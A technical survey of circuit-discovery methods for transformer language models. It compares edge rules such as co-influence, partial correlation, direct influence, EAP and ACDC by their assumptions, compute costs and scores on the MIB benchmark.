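A covariance matrix estimated from n prompts has a rank of at most n − 1. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri generate 100 prompt pairs per set and resample 75% of the available examples for each graph, so the 120 × 120 matrix has a rank of at most 74. It therefore has no inverse. The standard workaround is to add a small number λ to each diagonal entry before inverting:

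Ω = (Σ + λI)⁻¹

This ridge term treats every node's effect as if it contained extra independent noise with variance λ. The following values for x and y depend on the choice of λ. The last column is a new case in which z is x + y without any noise.

| λ | Shared cause | Shared effect with noise | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | No inverse |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.49 | −0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.41 | −0.76 |
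| 1 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.20 |

A larger λ shrinks the false edges from shared effects but restores some of the correlation from shared causes. When λ is very large, the partial correlation is approximately the covariance of the two nodes divided by λ, so ranking edges by it is the same as ranking them by covariance, with no correction for other nodes.

van Wieringen and Peeters (2014), in *Ridge Estimation of Inverse Covariance Matrices from High-Dimensional Data*, call a well-informed choice of the penalty crucial and discuss choosing it by how well the estimate fits data left out of the calculation. They also propose alternatives to this simple ridge term, which they regard as an ad hoc fix. None of these ridge methods sets weak connections to exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose the edges in a separate step. Here the five-edge limit does that, but it keeps five edges per node whether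 or not five stand out from the noise.

### Exact sums in the residual stream

The exact-sum column applies to transformers. x and y vary independently, but regression gives them a partial correlation of −1 because z and x together determine y. If z had noise with variance V, the value would be −1/(1 + V), so the false edge gets stronger as the noise gets smaller.

The residual stream is also an exact sum, and the states in one layer completely determine those in the next. Causal graphs usually rely on d-separation, a rule that uses the arrows to predict which variables become independent once others are known. Normally, an observed independence also means that an arrow is missing, but exact relationships make this inference invalid.

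In an example from *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023), X causes Y, Y causes Z, and Y is computed exactly from X. Once X is known, Y can't vary, so Y and Z are independent given X, and the usual inference would wrongly remove the arrow from Y to Z. *Factored space models* (2024) uses the average of several variables to show that sometimes no causal graph matches all the independences in the data. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an essay on choosing between candidate circuits, applies this point about determinism to neural networks, where every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below.

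Patch effects are single numbers rather than whole states, so they don't automatically satisfy the same sums, but they nearly do if the model is approximately linear. Restoring every position in a layer at once reproduces the clean output exactly, because all later computation depends only on those states. In a linear model, the separate effects of the positions in any layer would therefore add up to the full gap between the clean and corrupted outputs. The total for layer 3 would then equal the total for layer 4 on every prompt, and the covariance matrix would have no inverse, however many prompts were used.

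A real transformer is not linear, so its totals will differ somewhat. But the closer the totals are to each other, the more the partial correlations depend on λ. Two positions in the same layer may then have a negative edge only because their effects are parts of the same total.

### Direct influence in a linear model

Direct influence appears to avoid these problems, since it restores two nodes together and observes the result. A linear model shows what the weight measures:

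v = 0.8u + 0.2w

output = v + 0.3u

Here w is a separate input, and both u and w are 1 higher on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. The clean value of v is therefore also 1 higher. Restoring nodes in the corrupted run has these effects:

- Restoring u raises the output by 0.8 through v and by 0.3 directly, so E(u) = 1.1.
- Restoring v raises the output by 1.0, so E(v) = 1.0.
- Restoring both gives 1.0 from v and 0.3 directly from u, so E(u,v) = 1.3.

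The direct-influence weight is 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2, whereas the effect of u that passes through v is 0.8. Restoring u already gives v most of its clean value, so restoring v as well adds only the 0.2 that w contributes.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri interpret a large positive weight as meaning that v mediates part of u's effect. In this model the weight contains everything except the mediated part. Changing the strength of the link from u to v makes this clear:

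| Strength of link | E(u) | E(v) | E(u,v) | Direct-influence weight | Effect through v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2 |

The weight stays at 0.2 whether u influences v strongly or not at all. Without w, the weight would be zero, even if u acted entirely through v.

The same three measurements do contain the mediated effect:

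E(u) + E(v) − E(u,v) = 1.1 + 1.0 − 1.3 = 0.8

The separate effects of u and v each include the signal that passes from u through v, while the joint effect includes it only once. The difference E(u,v) − E(v) is 0.3, which is the part of u's effect that bypasses v.

These calculations are reliable only if the model is close to linear. Suppose the answer requires both u and v, as in an AND gate, and the two have no connection to each other. Then E(u) and E(v) are both 0 and E(u,v) is 1. The direct-influence weight is 1 and the overlap formula gives −1, although nothing passes from u to v. A safer test, similar to path patching, is to record v with only u restored, then insert that value in a run where u stays corrupted. In the linear example, this raises both v and the output by 0.8.

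The weight also causes a problem when combined with the five-edge limit. For two unconnected nodes in a linear model, E(u,v) − E(u) equals E(v), so a node with a large effect of its own would receive edges from many nodes that have no influence on it.

Paired patching is still worth doing because the effects of single nodes cannot determine the wiring. The values E(u) = 1.1 and E(v) = 1.0 would also arise if u affected only the output and v depended only on w, but restoring both would then raise the output by 2.1 instead of 1.3. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports a related problem in a toy network. Its four tests patched whole circuits and identified one best set of nodes, but they gave the same scores to all the wirings of those nodes that the paper compared.

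### Joint effects of real heads

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured joint effects for attention heads on IOI by patching corrupted activations into the clean run and recording the fall in the logit difference. Their "cross-interaction" for two heads corresponds to the interaction that Tan and colleagues define for two edges, and is the overlap formula with its sign reversed.

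They paired each inhibition head with each head that detects repeated tokens, attends to the previous token or performs induction. All 36 pairs had negative cross-interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503. The overlaps were therefore positive, as expected if the earlier heads act partly through the inhibition heads.

Positive cross-interactions are harder to interpret because redundancy is not their only cause. Removing the backup head 10.2 lowers the logit difference by only 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 once the name movers are removed. Redundancy causes this cross-interaction of +0.26. The inhibition heads also have positive cross-interactions with the two heads that lower the logit difference. For example, patching inhibition head 8.6 halves the negative effect of head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62. The linear formula explains this without redundancy, because the signal that 8.6 sends through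 10.7 lowers the logit difference.

The direct-influence weight is the effect of the second component once the first has been patched, which would be 0.31 and −0.62 for these two cases. This weight is a poor measure of mediation but is useful for finding backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the primary and backup name movers together lowered a similar IOI measure by 1.30, while the eleven heads' separate effects added up to 0.67. The joint effect was 4.6 times that of removing the primary heads alone, which implies that removing the backups lowered the measure by about 1.0 once the primary heads were gone.

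How two heads interact can also depend on which other heads are active. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of active and ablated heads for ten IOI heads. For each pair, they recorded the strongest redundancy and the strongest synergy (each head making the other more useful) found in any combination. Across pairs of name movers, these maximum values averaged 0.165 for redundancy and 0.272 for synergy, so the same pairs can show both. A direct-influence weight measures a pair in only one such context, the corrupted run with nothing else restored.

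The direction of patching also affects the single-node effects used to compute co-influence and partial correlation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that restoring name mover 9.9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The heads that detect repeated names showed the opposite pattern, with almost no effect when restored alone. Across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the rankings from the two directions correlated at 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, and at 0.919 when it swapped the two names. The corruptions in the patch-effect study keep a repeated name or swap names, so the direction may matter less there, but a graph built by corrupting the clean run could still differ.

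### Telling two sets of prompts apart

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri evaluate their graphs by corrupting IOI prompts in two ways, building many graphs from each set, and training a classifier to identify which corruption a graph came from. In the first comparison, one corruption replaces a name with a distractor and the other swaps the two names. Each set supplies 32 training graphs and 32 test graphs, with no prompts shared between the two groups. The results are averages over three random seeds, and chance performance is 0.5.

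The classifier is a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two classes of number lists, so each graph must first be converted into such a list. One option is to use subtree features, which count local patterns in the graph. Computing them involves labelling each node by its layer and position, combining each label with the neighbours' labels and the signs of the edges, repeating this a few times, and counting how often each pattern occurs. A simpler list has one entry for every possible edge, recording whether the edge is positive, negative or absent.

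The first comparison has an obvious shortcut because each name appears a different number of times in the two corrupted prompts. The second comparison is balanced because both corrupted prompts contain the correct name twice and the distractor once.

| Input to the classifier | First pair | Balanced pair |
|---|---|---|
| Co-influence, subtree features | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Partial correlation, subtree features | 0.552 | 0.917 |
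| Co-influence, edge signs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Partial correlation, edge signs | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Patch effects without a graph | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple features of the prompt text | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| Co-influence with shuffled edges | 0.505 | 0.500 |

With subtree features, partial correlation does much worse than co-influence on the first pair. The edge signs show that its graphs still contain nearly all the information needed, so the difference comes from how the features summarise the graph. One changed edge alters the patterns of every node around it, so subtree counts would suffer if the partial-correlation edges varied more between samples. Such variation would be unsurprising with fewer prompts than nodes. The result is not evidence about which rule finds more real connections.

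On the balanced pair, text features score close to chance while the graphs still work, so the graphs capture more than the number of names. They may still reflect other shortcuts, such as prompt length. The study's heat maps cover 11 token positions for one balanced corruption and 10 for the other. If the prompts used for classification also differ in length, the same position would hold different words in the two sets, which could change the patch effects even if the model's mechanism were the same. The text classifier did not detect a length difference, so either the lengths match in the full data or its six features don't include length.

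Shuffling which nodes the edges lead to reduces accuracy to chance. On the first pair, shuffling only the edge weights does too, with a score of 0.519. These controls establish that particular pairs of nodes have consistently different weights in the two sets, but not that the nodes in each pair interact. Renaming all the nodes in the same arbitrary way in every graph would make the edges wrong, but a classifier using edge signs would score exactly the same.

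The most demanding control uses only the patch effects, a list of 120 numbers with one per node. It separates both pairs perfectly, so the graph adds nothing to accuracy. The graph also adds nothing with four sets of prompts, two from IOI and two based on repeated tokens, where chance is 0.25. Edge signs scored 0.750, subtree features 0.708 and the patch effects alone 0.758. When Greater-Than prompts replaced one of the IOI sets, simple text features scored 0.763, higher than any of the graph features. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri acknowledge both baselines and present the graphs as a compressed form of the patching data in which one can inspect individual edges.

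They also note that all the graphs in a two-way comparison come from resampling just two sets of prompts. The accuracies measure how well the method recognises those two sets from new examples, not how well it would distinguish circuits for new tasks.

### Checking selected edges by paired patching

A separate experiment tests the edges themselves. Using the balanced corruptions, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri ranked candidate edges on half the prompts and tested 50 from each group on the other half. "Activation influence" measures how much patching the earlier node affects the activation of the later one. The table gives means and standard deviations, along with the number of edges whose influence was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests:

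| Edges tested | Activation influence | Significant | Mediation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest co-influence | 0.373 ± 0.059 | 50 of 50 | 0.018 ± 0.027 |
| Highest partial correlation | 0.305 ± 0.187 | 45 of 50 | 0.053 ± 0.178 |
| Random | 0.122 ± 0.253 | 29 of 50 | 0.073 ± 0.716 |
| Lowest co-influence | 0.102 ± 0.153 | 33 of 50 | 0.112 ± 0.454 |

Both correlation rules select pairs in which the earlier node influences the later one more than in random pairs. This result, measured on prompts that were not used to select the pairs, is the study's best evidence that the edges have some causal meaning.

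The random edges are a weak comparison, though. If they were drawn uniformly from all allowed pairs, about half would have no path between their nodes and therefore no influence. The average for random pairs with a path would then be about 0.24, which is much closer to the 0.373 for co-influence. The residual stream also copies each state forward, so patching a state will almost always strongly affect the next state at the same position. If the correlation rules mostly select such neighbours, their edges mainly reflect the architecture. Comparing the selected edges with random pairs at the same distance in layers and positions would test this.

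The mediation scores vary too much to rank the groups, and their definition is also a problem. The score is the effect of restoring both nodes minus the effect of restoring v alone. In the linear example this is 0.3, the part of u's effect that bypasses v. A score near zero is therefore expected if all of u's effect passes through v, but it could also mean that u has no effect. The top co-influence edges averaged 0.018, which is compatible with strong mediation but can't confirm it without E(u). The score also differs from the direct-influence weight, which subtracts E(u), so the experiment doesn't validate that weight either.

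Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri wanted to compare full graphs made with all three rules, but they did not build a full direct-influence graph because of the number of forward passes it needs. Mediation would be worth measuring if direct-influence graphs performed better than co-influence graphs, but the correlations would be enough if the two performed about equally. For now, the results support using co-influence to recognise a set of prompts and to shortlist pairs of nodes for intervention. The full comparison would not settle whether mediation matters if it used the current direct-influence weight, which can be zero for a perfect mediator. It would need to weight each edge by the effect that passes through v.

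## What each edge rule costs to compute

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri use 120 nodes and 100 prompt pairs, which is small enough to work out by hand how much computation each patch-effect rule takes. Below, a pass means running one prompt through the model once.

### A budget for 120 nodes

- Running every clean and corrupted prompt once takes 200 passes.
- Patching each node alone on every prompt pair takes 120 × 100 = 12,000 passes.
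- Patching each allowed pair of nodes together takes 7,140 × 100 = 714,000 passes.

The 12,000 passes give all the single-node effects. Co-influence and partial correlation both use these effects and differ only in the arithmetic that follows.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri state that computation grows in proportion to n for co-influence, n² for direct influence and n³ for partial correlation, where n is the number of nodes. The n³ term is a count of arithmetic operations and the other two are counts of passes, so the larger exponent doesn't mean that partial correlation takes the most computation. Inverting a 120 × 120 matrix takes on the order of 120³, or 1.7 million, operations, while one pass of GPT-2 small over ten tokens takes about a billion. The inversion therefore adds roughly 0.2% of one pass to the 12,000 passes.

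Direct influence needs about 60 times as many passes as the other two rules. Only 3,630 of the 7,140 pairs have a path between their nodes, and testing just those cuts the number of passes nearly in half, to 363,000.

Even the full 714,000 passes would have been feasible. ACDC timings on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, imply up to 350 GPT-2 small passes per second. At a tenth of that speed, the patching would take under six hours for each set of prompts.

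### Costs by rule

In the table, p is the number of prompts or prompt pairs, n is the number of nodes, and e is the number of candidate edges. For EAP-IG, m is the number of blends of the two prompts. For mask methods, t is the number of prompt pairs processed during training. The counts are approximate.

| Edge rule | Forward passes | Backward passes | Offline arithmetic | Memory beyond the model | Prompt pairs or training |
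|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 0 | 0 | Small matrix products for each edge | Little | Neither |
| Path patching of every edge, or ACDC | (e + 2)p | 0 | Averages | Outputs from both runs | Pairs |
| EAP | 2p | p | A dot product per edge and pair | Outputs and gradients of all nodes | Pairs |
| EAP-IG | (m + 2)p | mp | As for EAP | As for EAP | Pairs |
| Learned mask | Up to 3t | t | Rounding the gates | A separate input for each receiver | Both |
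| Contributions in one pass | p | 0 | One term per edge and prompt | Activations | Neither, unless nodes are learned features |
| Similar activations | p | 0 | A comparison per pair of nodes | Activations for all prompts | Neither |
| Co-influence | (n + 2)p | 0 | About n²p operations | One number per node and pair | Pairs |
| Partial correlation | (n + 2)p | 0 | As for co-influence, plus about n³ | An n × n matrix | Pairs |
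| Direct influence | (n + 2)p + ½n(n − 1)p | 0 | Averages | One number per pair of nodes | Pairs |

The table does not include the work of writing matched prompts. The spectral method of Zhang and colleagues avoids corrupted prompts, but its 100 task instances with five paraphrases each require 500 forward and 500 backward passes. It also needs gradients for weights, which take up more memory than gradients for activations. For GPT-2 small, storing all 100 averaged gradients at once takes about 28 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers.

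### Scaling up to 80 layers

The larger Llama models, with about 70 billion parameters, have 80 layers of 64 heads. That makes 3,160 pairs of layers with 4,096 head pairs each, or 12.9 million pairs of heads. With separate query, key and value inputs, the number of head-to-head edges is

3 × 3,160 × 4,096 = 38,830,080

Many large models have fewer edges than this formula gives, because several heads share the same keys and values. If the 64 heads of a layer share eight sets of keys and values, the query edges stay at 12.9 million, but the key edges and value edges drop to 1.6 million each, which brings the total down to 16.2 million. With a single shared set, the total would still be 13.3 million, because each head still has its own queries.

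This reduction applies to patching, where changing a shared key affects eight heads at once. A key-composition score also depends on the later head's query matrix, so eight heads with the same keys can still have eight different scores. None of the models in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* shares keys and values, so nobody has tested the map on this design.

The next table assumes 100 prompt pairs, only heads as nodes, and enough GPUs to run 100 passes per second. A backward pass counts as one pass.

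| Edge rule | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions or similar activations | 100 | 1 second |
| EAP | 300 | 3 seconds |
| EAP-IG with 30 blends | 6,200 | 1 minute |
| Co-influence or partial correlation | 512,200 | 1.4 hours |
| Direct influence, pairs in different layers | 1.3 billion | 150 days |
| Path patching, shared keys and values | 1.6 billion | 6 months |
| Path patching, separate keys and values | 3.9 billion | 15 months |

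Composition scores need no forward or backward passes. Richard Wang scored the 1.5 million head-to-head edges in Pythia-6.9B in 14 seconds. The larger model has 25 times as many of these edges, and its residual stream is twice as wide, which roughly doubles the arithmetic per edge. The same GPU would therefore need about 12 minutes, provided the program loads the weights in pieces.

The low compute estimate for partial correlation is based on 100 prompt pairs, which is far too few for 5,120 heads. Without a ridge term, the method would need at least 5,121 pairs, which take 26 million passes, or about three days. Inverting the covariance matrix would take less arithmetic than one pass of a 70-billion-parameter model over ten tokens.

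EAP needs few passes but can run out of memory. A simple implementation stores every sender's output at the full width of the stream. In GPT-2 small this is 157 vectors of 768 numbers, or about half a megabyte per token. In the 80-layer model it is 5,201 vectors of 8,192 numbers, or 170 megabytes per token, and the gradients at the receivers take up even more. Memory was already a constraint with GPT-2 medium in *Discursive Circuits* (2025), a study of how models process relations between parts of a text. The study ran EAP one prompt at a time on a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, and scoring 32 prompts took about a minute.

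### Measured runtimes

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using one H100 for each:

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s (5.2 hours) | 40,759 s (11.3 hours) | Not run |
| EAP | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s (46 minutes) | 2,931 s (49 minutes) | 3,042 s (51 minutes) |

ACDC and EAP take about twice as long with twice as many prompts. Edge Pruning takes nearly the same time regardless of the number of prompts, because it always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each. It becomes faster than EAP at roughly 25,000 prompts. Most circuit studies use a few hundred at most, so EAP is usually much faster.

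Running time also depends on the implementation. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports another comparison on an H100, in which EAP took 4 seconds and Edge Pruning took 2,921 seconds. Hsu and colleagues used heads as nodes and an older GPU, the A100. They found that ACDC often took hours, while EAP and contextual decomposition took similar, much shorter times.

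EAP takes three passes per prompt pair, while EAP-IG takes 12 with five blends and 62 with 30. Judging roughly by these counts, if EAP needs 21 seconds, EAP-IG with 30 blends should take about seven minutes. But even 1,000 blends still gave suboptimal circuits in *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind the answer to a single question.

Turning the scores into a connected circuit can also take time. *Query Circuits* compared taking the highest-scoring edges with building the circuit outwards along strong paths. In Llama-3.2-1B, the path method took longer for circuits with more edges, while taking the highest-scoring edges took the same time at any size. The two methods gave similar results on three tasks in GPT-2 small.

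*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) controls for compute time by giving EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask method the same 100 prompts and a limit of 30 minutes per run. All 120 runs of the mask method finished their 300 training updates within the limit. A shared time limit makes the comparison more practical, but it also means the ranking of methods could change on a faster GPU.

On a consumer GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory, computing the full communication map, including neurons, took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small, 4 minutes for Pythia-2.8B and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B. The head-to-head scores alone took 0.1 seconds for GPT-2 small.

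These times depend on an algebraic shortcut. In Pythia-6.9B, a head's QK and OV matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, but each is a product of narrower matrices with an inner dimension of 128. The program can therefore compute the exact norm of QK₂ · OV₁ without building either large matrix, which takes about a thousandth of the arithmetic. The shortcut needs only a few gigabytes, whereas storing the large matrices would take 137 gigabytes. Checking the map was harder than building it because the community ablations on Pythia-6.9B needed more memory than Richard Wang had.

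Edge Pruning needs much more hardware for large models. Because the gates give each receiver a different input, the program has to store every earlier output separately and build each input from them. For CodeLlama-13B, each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or about 1,120 GPU-hours, and used 600 gigabytes of system memory. The 80-layer model has ten times as many edges as CodeLlama-13B if its keys and values are separate.

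### Screening with a cheap rule

The usual way to save passes is to rank all candidates with a rule that takes little compute and patch only the top-ranked ones. In the 120-node example, co-influence keeps five edges per node, or 585 in total. Patching those pairs on 100 prompt pairs takes 58,500 passes. The single-node effects bring the total to 70,700, about a tenth of the passes needed to test every pair. Confirming edges on fresh prompts, as Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri did, also requires setting some prompts aside.

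A simpler screen keeps only the nodes with large effects. Keeping the top 50 leaves 1,225 pairs, which take 122,500 passes to test. This screen would miss two nodes that restore the answer only when patched together. Co-influence would miss connections with nearly constant effects, and composition scores would miss connections that run through an MLP.

The hybrid method of Gu and colleagues, which screens edges with EAP before training a mask, reduced the runtime of Edge Pruning from 2,921 to 1,579 seconds. They tested it only on IOI in GPT-2 small and did not optimise the cut-off, so the speedup could differ elsewhere.

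A strict cut-off can remove much of what a task needs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG circuits with ACDC circuits of the same size. In the four largest of its five models, the EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79–99%.

### Lower-precision patching

Another option is to make each pass faster and use less memory by replacing ACDC's usual 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. But *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that converting the whole model to 8 bits made ACDC much worse at finding the IOI circuit.

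The reason is rounding. The 8-bit format keeps so few digits that, between 8 and 16, it can represent only whole numbers, so adding 0.4 to 8 gives 8. If the change on an edge is that small relative to the rest of the sum, rounding removes it and ACDC measures no effect.

Per Attention Head Quantization keeps the sending head of the edge ACDC is testing at 32 bits, and runs the other heads at 8 bits and everything else at 16. Since ACDC visits edges in a known order, the program can load the next head's 32-bit weights while the GPU works on the current edge. In GPT-2, the method reduced ACDC's runtime by up to 80% and its memory use by up to 30%.

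The number of tests stays the same. An 80% reduction would cut ACDC's runtime from 18,783 seconds to about 3,760, which is still longer than Edge Pruning took. For the 80-layer model, it would cut path patching from 15 months to three. Later heads also process the signal at 8 bits, so rounding could still hide an edge that works through very small changes in those heads.

### Fewer nodes or fewer edges

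Grouping nodes saves more because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Combining the 64 heads of each layer into eight groups reduces 38.8 million edges to about 607,000. A researcher can test the groups first and split only those that matter. However, this can miss important heads if their effects cancel within a group. For example, a group could seem unimportant because it contains both a name mover head and a head that makes the correct answer less likely.

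Another option is to prune nodes instead of edges. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) train masks on attention and MLP blocks, heads and neurons, so the number of mask values grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons but over 600 million possible connections between neurons in different layers. Their method used a third to an eleventh of the GPU memory of earlier methods, and it ran on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40-gigabyte GPU. It identifies which components to keep but not which of them communicate, so a researcher who wants edges still has to test the connections among the remaining components.

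Keeping only the strongest edges of each node, known as sparsifying, makes a graph much easier to store and compare but doesn't reduce the computation needed to build it. Keeping five edges per head would reduce the 80-layer graph from 12.9 million head pairs to about 25,600 edges. But finding the strongest five requires a weight for every pair, so a direct-influence graph would still need all 1.3 billion passes. A fixed limit also drops real connections from any head that has more than five, such as an early head whose output many later heads read.

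## How the edge rules compare when tested

Nobody has a complete and certain circuit graph of GPT-2 or any other ordinary language model to check new graphs against. Researchers therefore test edge rules indirectly, mostly in four ways:

| Test | Question | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Does the rule find the edges of a known circuit? | Precision, recall, area under the curve |
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit still perform the task when everything else is ablated? | Faithfulness at one or many circuit sizes |
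| Stability | Does the rule select the same edges with other prompts or random seeds? | Jaccard similarity |
| Prediction | Does the circuit behave like the model on new cases? | Accuracy on new inputs, agreement with the model's answers |

Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the known circuit, and recall is the share of the known circuit's edges that the rule selects. If a rule selects 40 edges and 30 of them are in a known circuit of 60 edges, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.5. The area under the curve is the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. Jaccard similarity is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 edges have a similarity of 60/140, or 0.43.

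In ordinary models, the "known" circuit is usually one that researchers traced by hand, so a recovery test also penalises a rule for finding real edges the researchers missed. Rankings also change with the task. *IBCircuit* (2026) introduces another method for learning circuits and reports that this method recovers the known circuit better than ACDC on IOI but worse on Greater-Than.

### Calculating faithfulness

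Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model and with a model in which every component is ablated. If m is the output measure, N the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the fully ablated model, then

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model and 0.1 when everything is ablated. A circuit that reaches 2.9 on its own has a faithfulness of 2.8/3.4 = 0.82. A circuit that leaves out the heads working against the correct answer might reach 4.5, which gives 4.4/3.4 = 1.29. The higher score is better if the aim is to find what helps the model, but the score closer to 1 is better if the aim is to reproduce what the model does.

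Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use a separate measure for each aim. They calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plot it against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so zero is best.

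A useless ranking still gets a CPR of about 0.25. If f is 0 at every size up to 50% of the edges and 1 for the full model, the area under the straight line from 50% to 100% is 0.25. The CMD is then about 0.75, close to what random rankings score in the benchmark.

Both measures give most of their weight to large circuits. Under the trapezoidal rule, the circuit with half the edges gets a weight of 0.4, while the one with 1% of the edges gets 0.0075. An edge rule that finds an excellent small circuit therefore scores only slightly better than a rule that needs ten times as many edges. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) propose a logarithmic scale for circuit size to give small circuits more weight.

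### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenging part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, and a specially trained model whose circuit is known. MIB includes only some pairs of model and task, since GPT-2 small, for example, can't answer the science questions.

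The table gives CMD for three of these pairs and the area under the curve for the model with the known circuit. All the listed methods that need a replacement value use activations from corrupted prompts.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit (area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
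| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best overall, but its lead on CMD is small. Across all 11 combinations of model and task, it averages 0.068 and plain EAP averages 0.075. The gap is much larger on CPR, where EAP-IG averages 1.56 and EAP averages 0.93.

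On IOI in Qwen, EAP's CPR of 0.26 is almost exactly that of a useless ranking, but its CMD of 0.15 is far better than chance. According to Zhang and Wang, the official evaluation ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR and by their absolute scores for CMD. So EAP probably found many of the edges that matter but got the sign of their effects wrong.

Patching every edge does badly on Qwen, even though it measures each edge's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may have hurt its results. Another possible reason is that it measures edges one at a time, while a faithfulness test removes thousands together. But the mask method evaluates many edges jointly, and it doesn't perform best either.

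Node methods are at a disadvantage because MIB counts a node as all its outgoing edges, so a head uses up the same amount of the size limit whether it matters to one receiver or a hundred. MIB also favours methods that replace activations with corrupted ones, because its own test does the same. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 with corrupted activations, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants.

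### Later results and scores above 1

In 2025 the benchmark became a shared task, and three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining methods worked well. Compared with EAP-IG alone, an average of three EAP variants and a learned mask raised CPR on IOI from 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen.

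Another team noticed that some edges had positive EAP-IG scores in some samples of prompts and negative scores in others. The team dropped these edges and changed how it assembled the circuit, which gave some of the lowest CMDs. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama, the same method had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. The path search of Brunello and colleagues had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen, so a good result on the most-studied model may not carry over to others.

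Zhang and Wang's curvature correction, applied in several steps, improved on both EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports first place on the official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6. That score appears to be CPR, which would mean the circuits typically favour the correct answer several times as strongly as the full model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise CPR for rewarding this overshoot. On MIB's public test data, circuits found by their own method scored better on CMD than those from *Matryoshka attribution*.

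They also measure what happens when the circuit is removed and the rest of the model stays intact:

kill = (m(N) − m(N without C)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If removing the circuit in the earlier example lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.8, kill is 1.7/3.4 = 0.5. A circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 and a low kill score if backup heads take over when it is removed. A related measure, "net", subtracts the average damage the removal does to other tasks, so a circuit made of general-purpose heads scores poorly.

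CPR values from different studies may not be comparable. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) lists values of 0.97 to 1.00 for EAP-IG on IOI, while MIB's range from 1.63 to 3.20. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, CPR and CMD add up to almost exactly 1, which happens when the curve never rises above 1. Different edge selection methods could explain the gap, since ranking by absolute score also keeps heads that make the correct answer less likely.

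### Models with built-in circuits

InterpBench is a collection of transformers with circuits that are known from the way researchers built them. Tan and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Write a program for a task in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.
2. Use a compiler called Tracr to turn the program into transformer weights.
3. Train a new transformer to carry out the same computation in the same components, but with weights more like those of an ordinarily trained model.

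The third step is useful because compiled weights look very different from trained ones, and an edge rule might score well only because of that difference. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for IOI, and the last column of the MIB table comes from that model.

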